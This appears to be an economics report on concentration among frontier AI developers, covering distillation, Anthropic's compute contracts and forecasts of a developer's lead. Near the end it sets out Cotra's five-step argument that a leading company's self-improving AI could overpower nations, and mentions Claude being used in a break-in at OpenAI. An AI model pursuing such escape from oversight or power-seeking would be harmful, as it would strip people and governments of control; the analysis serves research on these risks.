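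Distillation is the most promising route for followers, because it gives them some of the benefit of compute that the leader has already paid for. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with the 37 billion that R1 uses at a time. It scored 84 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97 percent, but only 34 percent on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72 percent.

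Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. A follower would still have to do a lot of reinforcement learning itself, because a model also has to learn from its own mistakes.

Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation makes followers several times as efficient, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. A threefold saving, for example, would reduce a tenfold gap to an effective gap of about 3.3. The evidence is thin because one example measures savings in training text and another in model size, and neither translates directly into compute.

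On the catch-up estimate described earlier, the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, or about two- to threefold in three months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that is only three months behind must therefore have found a further saving of roughly four- to fivefold. That agrees with Epoch AI's "several", but the check is rough because distillation already contributes to the general trend and the compute gap between any two developers may not be exactly tenfold.

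Automated research could change each route. Agents might help followers read papers, reconstruct methods and test them, which could speed up copying. But as Epoch AI points out, leaders can run more copies of better agents. If leaders also kept their strongest models private, they would close off distillation, the one route that clearly favours followers.

### Researchers who leave to start companies

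Researchers who leave a leading company to found their own take some of its know-how with them and add a competitor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now leads the field alongside OpenAI.

Later founders have had mixed results. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023. It raised $20 billion, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris the same year as xAI. According to deals collected by Cen and colleagues, the lithography company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 for about 11 percent of the company, which values Mistral at about €12 billion. Mistral then borrowed $830 million for a data centre in March 2026 and raised more from investors that September. Cohere, whose founders include a former Google researcher, raised $270 million in June 2023.

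These sums are large for start-ups but small for frontier developers. ASML's investment would have paid for less than a quarter of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Founders can evidently leave with enough knowledge to build a good model, but staying at the frontier takes much more money than most have raised. The sale of xAI also shows that a new developer may not stay independent.

Automation makes it easier to leave a leading AI company and start a new one, because founders need to persuade fewer colleagues to join them. It also makes leaving harder, because founders lose access to their old employer's internal agents and experiment records. Epoch AI notes that researchers also move from small companies and universities to the leading companies.

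### Signs to watch for

The usage index is a poor early warning of concentration among frontier developers. When two firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares. In July, the largest provider on OpenRouter had 19 percent of the traffic and every other provider had less than 16 percent, so a merger of the top two would have added at most 608 points. The index would still have been below 1,800, even though the merger might have removed one of the few developers able to train a frontier model.

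Several series moving together are better evidence than one moving alone. The cut-offs below are judgements, set outside the range of recent figures.

| Series | Would suggest concentration | Would suggest fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Model market shares | HHI above 1,800 by both usage and revenue | More developers with substantial revenue, as well as traffic |
| Gaps among the leaders | One developer stays ahead for several rounds of releases, in most subjects | A fourth or fifth developer comes within a month or two of the leader |
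| Lag of the best open model at release | More than six months, for several releases in a row | Less than two months, for models from more than one developer |
| Business relationships | HHI and the top tenth's share both rise | Both fall |
| New companies | Founders sell to larger firms or stop training their own models | A company founded since 2023 reaches the frontier and stays independent |

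The signs in different rows could conflict. If open models fell a year behind while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stayed level with one another, the industry would become more concentrated without any one company winning. Cheap models could also account for most usage while a few developers kept most of the revenue.

Delayed releases would distort the capability series. Raschka compares open models with closed ones that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader that used to release each new model after one month began holding it for six, its public models would appear to improve more slowly for a while. Followers' measured lag could then shrink while the leader's real advantage grew.

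## The contracts that bind frontier developers to suppliers

A developer's contracts determine how easily it could lose its chips and how much it would owe a supplier it no longer needed, which market shares don't show. Most of these contracts were secret until Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which has newer figures, on 2 November. We can use these filings to roughly test Williamson's prediction that firms buy standard inputs on the market, sign long contracts with safeguards for more specific inputs, and own the most specific ones.

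### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects to spend nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, and about $213.8 billion is conditional or under contracts that can still be terminated, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026).

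Anthropic's firmest commitments are to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum sums Anthropic owes them whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes a much looser arrangement with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that trains the Grok models.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Yearly average | How Anthropic can leave |
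|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | The same, and for any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
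| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic has take-or-pay contracts with Google and Amazon, so if it spends less than the minimum with either, it must pay the difference. Coal mines and power plants have similar contracts, many of which last longer.

The length of the commitments fits Williamson's prediction fairly well. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic largely with their own chips, TPUs and Trainium respectively, and a developer has to adapt its software to each. SpaceXAI rents out Nvidia chips, which any developer could use, and its contract is the easiest to end. Microsoft's deal fits less well, because it is also mainly for Nvidia chips but runs for six and a half years. Four contracts are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic blacked out prices and many other terms in the versions it published.

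These contracts are meant to last a decade, but they change quickly. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the October filing and rose by $6.8 billion within a week. Williamson expected long contracts to need frequent adjustment. Adjusting these has been easy so far because Anthropic has wanted more capacity every time, but it will be harder when one side wants less.

### The price of short commitments

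In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its $9.86 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. This spending was the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

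Anthropic scrambled to find capacity after demand for its coding products took it by surprise, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. It did not choose short commitments for their flexibility, and in the case of SpaceXAI, the supplier wanted the short term. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Elon Musk: "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

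Anthropic's rent was $1.25 billion a month under the terms SpaceX described in June. By October the companies had agreed on about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects this December. That is about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the average yearly minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Anthropic's largest source of compute in early 2027 may therefore be a direct competitor that can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice.

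Either side can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so Anthropic could lose the capacity by the end of May. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that much of the intended replacement arrives after that. Of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments, Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion to fall due by the end of September 2027. The new TPU capacity that Anthropic (2026) announced in April with Google and the chip company Broadcom starts coming online in 2027, but large parts of Anthropic's later TPU orders are for 2028 to 2031.

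In one rough estimate, analysts at PitchBook (2026) thought that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, software changes and slower service, or two and a half to four months' payments at the June rent. In theory, SpaceXAI could demand up to that much extra before Anthropic would do better to leave. The estimate assumes that Anthropic could find capacity elsewhere. Having several suppliers normally protects a developer, but in a shortage the others may have no capacity to spare, so even a developer using standard chips can be open to hold-up.

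SpaceX depends on Anthropic too. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of each supplier's contract with that supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Yearly value of Anthropic's contract as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale (data centres) | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai (cloud) | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | 4.1% |
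| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

A supplier with 63 percent of its revenue at stake doesn't necessarily need a long contract, because it may be able to sell the same capacity to another customer. If another developer would pay almost as much for SpaceX's chips, SpaceX loses little when Anthropic leaves, and it may want the chips back to train Grok. Nscale is in a weaker position because it is building far more capacity than its existing business could support. Losing Anthropic as a customer would barely affect the three big cloud companies' revenue, but it would noticeably affect the value of their investments.

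### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic in instalments from 2023 (Fortune, 2026), and another $5 billion this year. At the end of September, Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March. Amazon has offered a further $15 billion, available in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for using its capacity, and Google has offered a further $20 billion that depends partly on Anthropic's revenue.

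A stake like this protects Anthropic much better against a supplier withholding capacity than against one raising prices. If a supplier that owns 12 percent of Anthropic charged it an extra $1 billion, the supplier would lose $120 million through its shares and still be $880 million better off. But if Amazon withheld capacity and the delay reduced the value of its stake by 5 percent, it would lose about $12 billion on paper, more than the $11 billion that Anthropic owes it in an average year. Anthropic therefore needs the contract itself to protect it against price increases.

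The investors have little formal control in return. Unless they waive the limits, Amazon can own at most 12 percent of Anthropic and Google 14.99 percent, and both hold non-voting shares. A company owned by the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. GM also had far less say in Fisher Body than its 60 percent stake implied, but at Anthropic the terms of the shares themselves separate investment from control.

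Amazon does have some leverage as a lender. It holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that it could not convert into shares without exceeding its limit. When the loans come due, Amazon may recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

Anthropic still regards these suppliers as a danger. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's warnings that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from how it uses their machines. Anthropic has spent years on software that distributes work among chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. In Williamson's terms, this is an investment in making its assets less specific to any one supplier.

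Anthropic is also moving towards its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct, which gives it more control over the machines. Outside partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the equipment for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion.

### Customers who can walk away

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, less than 4 percent of the minimum that Anthropic owes the three cloud companies. Anthropic is trying to narrow the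 gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

This also fits Williamson's theory, since a business that uses Claude through a standard interface can switch to a rival model fairly cheaply. But it leaves Anthropic committed to its suppliers without a matching commitment from its customers, and if demand fell, its ability to pay would depend on its cash and its investors.

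### Betting on automated research

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or having AI develop its own successors, as the core of the plan Anthropic presents to investors, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

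According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, Anthropic also disclosed in the amendment that it has in the past failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research until after they happened, and that it thinks this could happen again. The company has concluded that no current model meets the definition. It does not plan to let Claude design frontier models on its own without effective human oversight, and is considering changes to its policy to guarantee this. A prospectus is a poor source of neutral forecasts, since lawyers want to list every risk and the company wants to impress investors. Even so, the admission is surprising, because few companies would volunteer that they had misjudged the speed of their own work.

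A developer that cannot tell how fast its research is moving today cannot know how much compute it will need in 2033. If experiments remain the bottleneck, cheap research labour will make Anthropic want far more compute than its contracted minimum. If its agents learn to get the same results from much less compute, Anthropic could still owe the minimum payments for machines it has no use for.

### How Google, OpenAI and open-weight developers compare

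**Google** designs its own chips, owns its data centres and trains its own models. Its cloud business cannot hold up its research laboratory, because the same executives run both. But Google still needs TSMC to make the chips and a few other companies to supply the memory, and these suppliers could hold Google up. Ownership also creates an internal conflict, because Google can either rent a TPU to Anthropic or use it to train Gemini. One purpose of Anthropic's contract is to protect it if Google changes its mind.

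Google has used its own TPUs for its services since 2015, when no outside supplier sold anything similar, so it did not integrate in response to automated AI research. Langlois warned about this kind of history in interpreting vertical integration. An owner also has to pay for machines even if nobody wants to use them, a cost that a tenant can avoid. In October 2026, Google lost about half a trillion dollars of market value after investors saw how much it was spending, according to *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

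**OpenAI** now has many suppliers, but for years it relied almost entirely on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft later kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, which it gave up in the restructuring of October 2025. Under that restructuring, Microsoft took a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also secured the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. In property-rights terms, this licence leaves Microsoft better off if the two companies fall out, so it has less to fear from investing in the partnership.

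OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). About $300 billion of this is with Oracle. Amazon's share appears to be around $138 billion, since Amazon has $248 billion in contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and Anthropic's minimum is $110 billion of that. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no public cancellation terms, so it is hard to say how firm these sums are. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and none of any other buyer's, but OpenAI has published no filing comparable to Anthropic's.

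Oracle probably has the most to lose from a dispute with OpenAI. Every dollar that AIStockWire counts for Oracle comes from OpenAI, and Oracle has to build the data centres before OpenAI pays for using them. If OpenAI asked for better terms halfway through, Oracle would have to find another tenant for a very large amount of space. OpenAI has protected itself by spreading its orders among suppliers and designing its own chip with Broadcom. In an October 2025 deal, AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. Amazon and Google, by contrast, bought shares in their customer.

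American export controls restrict which chips **open-weight developers** such as Moonshot and DeepSeek can buy, and no supply contract can protect them from a change in government policy. Chinese chips, above all Huawei's, are a partial alternative. Some of these developers also have a cloud company as a shareholder. Alibaba, for example, owns part of Moonshot and, much like Google, combines chips, cloud and models.

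A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to demand better terms from those who come to depend on the model, which is a large part of why businesses like such models. But any cloud company can then run the model, usually without paying the developer, so much of the money goes to whoever owns the machines, as Teece would predict.

| Developer | Who is most exposed to hold-up | Main protections |
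|---|---|---|
| Google | Google, to the makers of its chips and memory | Own chip designs, large orders, common ownership of cloud and models |
| OpenAI | Oracle, which is building for one customer | Several suppliers, own chip design; a stake and a licence for Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, to SpaceXAI; Nscale, to Anthropic | Minimum payments, suppliers' stakes, software for several kinds of chip |
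| Moonshot and DeepSeek | The developer, to chip suppliers and governments | Economical use of compute, Chinese chips, investors with clouds |

### Data and training environments

Data contracts are much closer to ordinary market purchases. Before its share sale in 2024, Reddit disclosed that it had licensed its users' posts for a total of $203 million under contracts lasting two to three years. Google was one buyer, and OpenAI signed a deal a few months later. Williamson would expect such short terms for an input with low specificity.

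Training environments and human-graded examples are more sensitive, because the supplier learns what each developer is trying to improve. Scale AI, which prepares training data, worked for several leading developers at once until June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of it and hired its chief executive. Although Meta's shares carried no votes, Google and OpenAI reportedly moved to cut back their work with Scale, and rival suppliers gained business. The developers could replace Scale within months, so its services cannot have been very specific to them. They cut back because they did not want to show their research to a company part-owned by a competitor.

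Something similar can happen to research software. Many companies used Neptune's tool to track and debug training runs. OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune in December 2025, and Neptune then announced that it would stop serving outside customers. Hold-up alone does not easily explain why the deal took the tool away from other companies.

### Buying teams

Large companies have acquired researchers without buying the firms that employ them. In 2024, Microsoft paid about $650 million to license the technology of the start-up Inflection and hired most of its staff. Google paid about $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI, whose founders returned to Google. Both start-ups survived as much smaller companies, and their investors got their money back.

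These deals illustrate Hart and Moore's point that buying a firm does not buy its workers' skills. The buyers paid mainly for people and for permission to use what they knew, and left behind assets that mattered less. But competition law may explain the form of the deals as much as economics does, since a full takeover is more likely to trigger a merger review. Britain's competition authority decided it could review the Inflection deal as a merger anyway, and then cleared it.

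No contract binds a developer's staff for long. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI without getting a seat on the board, but it gave the staff somewhere to go by offering them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since created a class of voting shares for employees, who lose them if they join a competitor. The shares carry votes only on limited matters and no claim on profits, so a departing researcher loses very little. California law also prevents most employers in the state from stopping staff who want to join a rival.

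### Terms that forbid building a rival

A company that rents a model usually has to agree not to use it to compete with the model's developer. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid building competing products or training competing models without its approval, and Google has a similar rule for Gemini. These clauses matter more as research becomes automated, because the purpose of a research agent is to build AI models. A newcomer may rent Claude to write accounting software, but it needs Anthropic's permission to use Claude to develop a competing model.

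The wording leaves a lot undecided. For example, many businesses adapt small models for their own products, and it is not obvious when one becomes a competitor. In practice the provider decides what the contract leaves open, because it can see how a customer uses the model and can cut off access.

Anthropic used this kind of power twice in 2025. In June, it cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. In August, it withdrew OpenAI's own access, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, but offered to keep allowing comparisons and safety tests. OpenAI could use its own models, but Windsurf had to find Claude capacity elsewhere for the customers who had come to it for Claude.

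Such clauses are weaker against a customer that hides its purpose, as the accusations of distillation against Chinese developers suggest. A lawsuit may be impractical if the customer is abroad, and the provider may discover the breach only after the rival model is finished. The clauses therefore work best against companies that can be sued and want to keep a good relationship with the provider. For those companies, the main alternative is open-weight models with permissive licences. DeepSeek, for example, explicitly allows people to train other models on R1's outputs.

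### Why developers rent instead of own

Frontier developers other than Google mostly get compute through long contracts, rather than by owning it or simply buying it on the market. Minimum payments, suppliers' shareholdings and loans reinforce these contracts. The developers buy data on the market and keep their core research inside the firm. This is close to what the theory predicts for each input, but at least three other explanations would also produce long contracts for compute.

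One explanation is scarcity. A developer that expects a shortage will sign for ten years to be sure of getting chips, even standard ones it could use anywhere. The high price of short-term capacity and Anthropic's willingness to rent from SpaceXAI both support this explanation. Scarcity should matter less as suppliers build more, and compute contracts would then presumably get shorter, as coal contracts did.

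Finance is another explanation for these contracts. A company that builds data centres has to borrow, and lenders want a tenant who must pay. Developers also need credit. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for rent, at 9 percent interest that is added to the debt every quarter. After five years without repayment, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion. Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the $69.8 billion due over the following year but not to buy what it has agreed to rent. Limited wealth, which Hart and Moore leave out, seems to matter a great deal. But finance and specificity overlap, because a lender worries about losing the tenant mainly when the building would be worth much less to the next one.

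The last is market power. Amazon and Google want large customers for chips that compete with Nvidia's, and funding Anthropic in stages as it uses more capacity helps to secure one. A developer might also sign for more chips than it needs to keep them from its rivals. There is little sign that suppliers demand exclusivity, since Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX at once, though the confidential parts of the contracts could contain weaker restrictions. Competition law may also explain why the cloud companies hold non-voting minority stakes, since an outright purchase of Anthropic or OpenAI would face a long investigation. Anthropic's founders have also arranged its shares so that nobody could take control without them, even if a merger made economic sense.

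These explanations predict different things once chips are easier to get. If scarcity is the main cause of long contracts, developers should move to shorter ones for every kind of chip. If specificity is the main cause, contracts for Nvidia's chips should get shorter, while those for custom chips and dedicated sites stay long. If developers lease data centres because they can't afford to own them, the richest developers should start buying the buildings and machines.

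## Simulations and forecasts of a developer's lead

Anthropic's compute contracts run into the 2030s, and its ability to pay for them depends partly on how many rivals it has by then. Forecasts range from one dominant developer to many developers selling at cost. Much of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions that nobody can yet check.

### Expensive training and cheap copies

Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that training a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. A developer with many customers can spread the cost of training across them, which economists call an economy of scale. Developers also benefit from economies of scope. A model that writes code can draft contracts too, so its owner can enter a second market at little extra cost.

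Suppose training costs 1,000 and serving each customer costs 1. A developer with 1,000 customers has an average cost of 2 per customer, while a developer with 100 customers has an average cost of 11. The larger developer can profit at a price of 3, but the smaller one would lose money at that price.

Suppose two developers with equally good models have 500 customers each. Either could win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they may undercut each other until the price reaches 1 and neither recovers its training costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it in September 2024. Within 18 months of releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent, and many observers believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

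Fierce competition now can therefore lead to concentration later, if some developers run out of money. Korinek and Vipra examine two routes to concentration. One is market tipping, in which an early leader attracts customers, uses the revenue and experience to improve its product, and pulls further ahead until the others give up. The other is vertical integration, in which a company that controls chips, cloud services or a popular application could favour its own model.

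The market had not tipped toward one company when they wrote. The first draft of their paper, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Sales spread across companies more slowly than capability did. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both relied on GPT-4, together still received 69 percent of spending on generative AI.

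Eventual concentration depends on training costs staying high relative to total customer spending. If revenue grows faster than the cost of staying at the frontier, the market can support more developers. Automated research replaces some salaries with compute, but it could still raise that cost by making far more experiments worth running. The cost of those experiments doesn't depend on how many customers the resulting model has.

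### Profit from applications

In *Up the Stack* (August 2026), Narayanan and Kapur start from similar costs but expect several developers to stay at the frontier and competition to push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. Developers would then have to look for profit in products built on the models. At least three companies sell models that perform alike, customers can switch between them easily, and cheaper open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of tasks.

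They compare AI with six older industries that needed a lot of capital: railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chipmaking. In the first four, the companies that built the infrastructure mostly ended up with thin profits while their customers gained a great deal. Cloud companies avoided thin profits by making it costly for customers to leave, and TSMC did so by becoming almost the only maker of the most advanced chips.

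One of their calculations makes the developers' position look worse than it is. They estimate that recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years, at a net profit margin of 5 percent, would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. But companies normally subtract the cost of equipment as it wears out before they calculate net profit, so a company with a 5 percent net margin has already recovered that year's share of its investment and needs much less revenue. The argument about competition does not depend on this figure.

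Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to make their products hard to leave. A customer can replace one model with another in a few hours, but would struggle to replace an AI agent that has worked with every team for two years and picked up knowledge nobody wrote down. Microsoft and Google have an advantage in this kind of business because they already sell to most large companies.

If this is right, the number of frontier developers may be a poor measure of how much choice customers have. Four developers could share the market equally, for a concentration index of 2,500, while each customer was effectively tied to one of them. Developers would also take over applications that other companies now build on their models, becoming more vertically integrated.

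All of this depends on models staying nearly interchangeable. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that a sudden leap by one developer would upset their forecast, but they consider one highly implausible. Their evidence comes from models sold to the public. Developers could go on selling similar models while their private research systems became very different, and customers would not notice until one developer released a model its rivals could not match.

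### A simulation of two competing blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used computer simulations to find out when an early lead in AI keeps growing. The competitors are two blocs of countries, not two companies, and AI in the model can do any work that people can. The simulation follows three gaps between the leader and the follower:

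- technology, or how capable each side's AI is;
- deployment, or how widely each economy uses it;
- hardware, or how much computing capacity each side has.

Half of the runs also follow a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories, which grows slowly as the richer side invests more.

Each gap tends to close by itself as the follower copies and builds, unless AI speeds up its own development enough to widen the technology gap. But the gaps also feed one another. Using AI more widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI is worth using more widely. Let *b* be the strength of the first effect and *c* the strength of the second, and let *p* and *q* be the yearly rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would otherwise close. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

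*b* × *c* > *p* × *q*.

If both gaps would close at 20 percent a year, *p* × *q* is 0.04. With *b* and *c* both at 0.3, *b* × *c* is 0.09, so the lead grows even though each gap would shrink if it were the only one.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use AI more widely only if it buys more machines. Let *h* be the rate at which the hardware gap would close and *m* the strength with which extra income turns into extra hardware. If investment responds quickly, the lead now grows when

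*b* × *m* > *p* × (*h* − *m*).

With *p* and *h* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.05, *b* must exceed 0.6, twice its value in the previous example. A hardware shortage therefore makes it harder for a lead to sustain itself, but the leader can still extend its lead by spending its extra income on hardware.

Sytsma ran the simulation 4,000 times with randomly drawn values. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly.

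| Head start | Runs in which the gap tends to close | Runs with a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, quick investment | The same, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 21% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 21% | 62% | 58% |

The lead was self-reinforcing in 79 percent of all runs. In 51 percent of all runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the other 28 percent, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer by the end. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap tended to close. Sytsma also stresses that a self-reinforcing lead need not be permanent, since conditions can change.

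Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included AI that widened the technology gap by improving itself. In another 80, the leader reached the 100-fold gap by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the remaining 2 by the loop between use and improvement alone.

### The range behind the result

These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma used for the technology gap's own yearly growth rate, which was drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. The gap widens by itself when this rate is above zero, so about 62 percent of the runs, or 2,500, had a self-reinforcing lead from the start. Of these, 78 percent reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the remaining 1,500 or so.

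A reader who thinks there is, for example, a 20 percent chance that AI research will reinforce a lead in this way should therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about 20 percent of cases, not 51 percent.

The top of the range is itself a rough estimate. It assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for overall technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can. Progress at the earlier pace corresponds to a growth rate of 1.4 a year, and the extra speed is three times that, which gives

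0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

rounded down to 0.50. If the leader kept only a twentieth of the speed-up, the top of the range would be about 0.10. Only a quarter of the draws would then be above zero, and all of those only slightly.

The results apply imperfectly to companies. A country that falls behind has to pay for most of its data centres out of its own income, whereas a company can raise money from investors who expect it to catch up, rent chips from the leader's suppliers, and hire the leader's staff. Companies also copy one another quickly. Even at the fastest catch-up rate Sytsma allows, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve, but rivals released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

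Other differences make dominance easier for a company. A failing developer can go bankrupt or sell itself to a rival, which countries rarely do. The simulation also assumes competitive markets, so it doesn't model a leader raising its prices or refusing to sell.

### Why a few months might be enough

The best-known argument that one developer could pull away needs only a small lead. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, sets out a short version of it, which we can break down into five steps:

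1. The leading developers are within a few months of one another.
2. Once AI does most AI research, capabilities improve much faster.
3. Followers stay a few months behind instead of catching up. (Cotra leaves this step implicit.)
4. At the faster pace, a few months amount to a very large difference in capability.
5. The leader can use that difference before anyone stops it.

The fourth step depends on the same arithmetic as the disadvantage of using an older research agent. A developer three months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, twice as capable if it doubles every three months, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

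The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's can grow even if the leader's head start in time stays the same, but only while progress is speeding up. If capability settled into doubling every three months, a leader three months ahead would stay twice as capable as the follower indefinitely. That would be a strong commercial position, but not obviously an unbeatable one.

Cotra thinks the leading company could have AI so far ahead that neither human institutions nor other AI systems could defend against it. Police and armed forces might then have to rely on the company's AI for protection. Or the company could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons. She says the result depends on how fast progress becomes, so her conclusion assumes a rapid acceleration.

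In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the possibility that a temporary American lead over China could become durable because AI can help build better AI, but he did not predict that it would.

### Four reasons a lead might not last

**Diminishing returns** could stop the acceleration. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or AI researchers may have to wait for experiments because extra labour cannot replace scarce compute. Research on whether the acceleration would last is close to evenly balanced, since Tadepalli found that progress sustained its own acceleration in about half of his random draws. Diminishing returns would give a follower time to learn the leader's existing ideas, though they would not help it find new ones.

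Copying could shorten the gap. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026 and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets. The break-in shows that better AI can make a leader's methods harder to protect, even as it makes them more valuable. But a follower that stole everything today and took three months to train a model would still be three months behind when it finished. If the leader's capability were doubling monthly, that would be an eightfold gap.

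**Shared suppliers** give followers some protection. Korinek and Vipra found that Nvidia supplied every leading developer in their survey. A chip company has good reason to keep selling to several large customers, because it would have little bargaining power with only one. The leader also cannot buy all the chips, because rivals have contracts for capacity years ahead. This protection is weaker if the leader can improve its AI through better software alone, because it could then pull ahead using the chips it already has, even if its rivals received every chip they had ordered.

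**Government intervention** could stop the leader from freely using its advantage, but late action may not work. Sytsma simulated a follower trying to limit the leader's chips and hardware investment once the leader was five times as rich. In runs without self-improving AI where the leader would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, medium-strength measures prevented it 68 percent of the time. In such runs with self-improving AI, they prevented it only 6 percent of the time.

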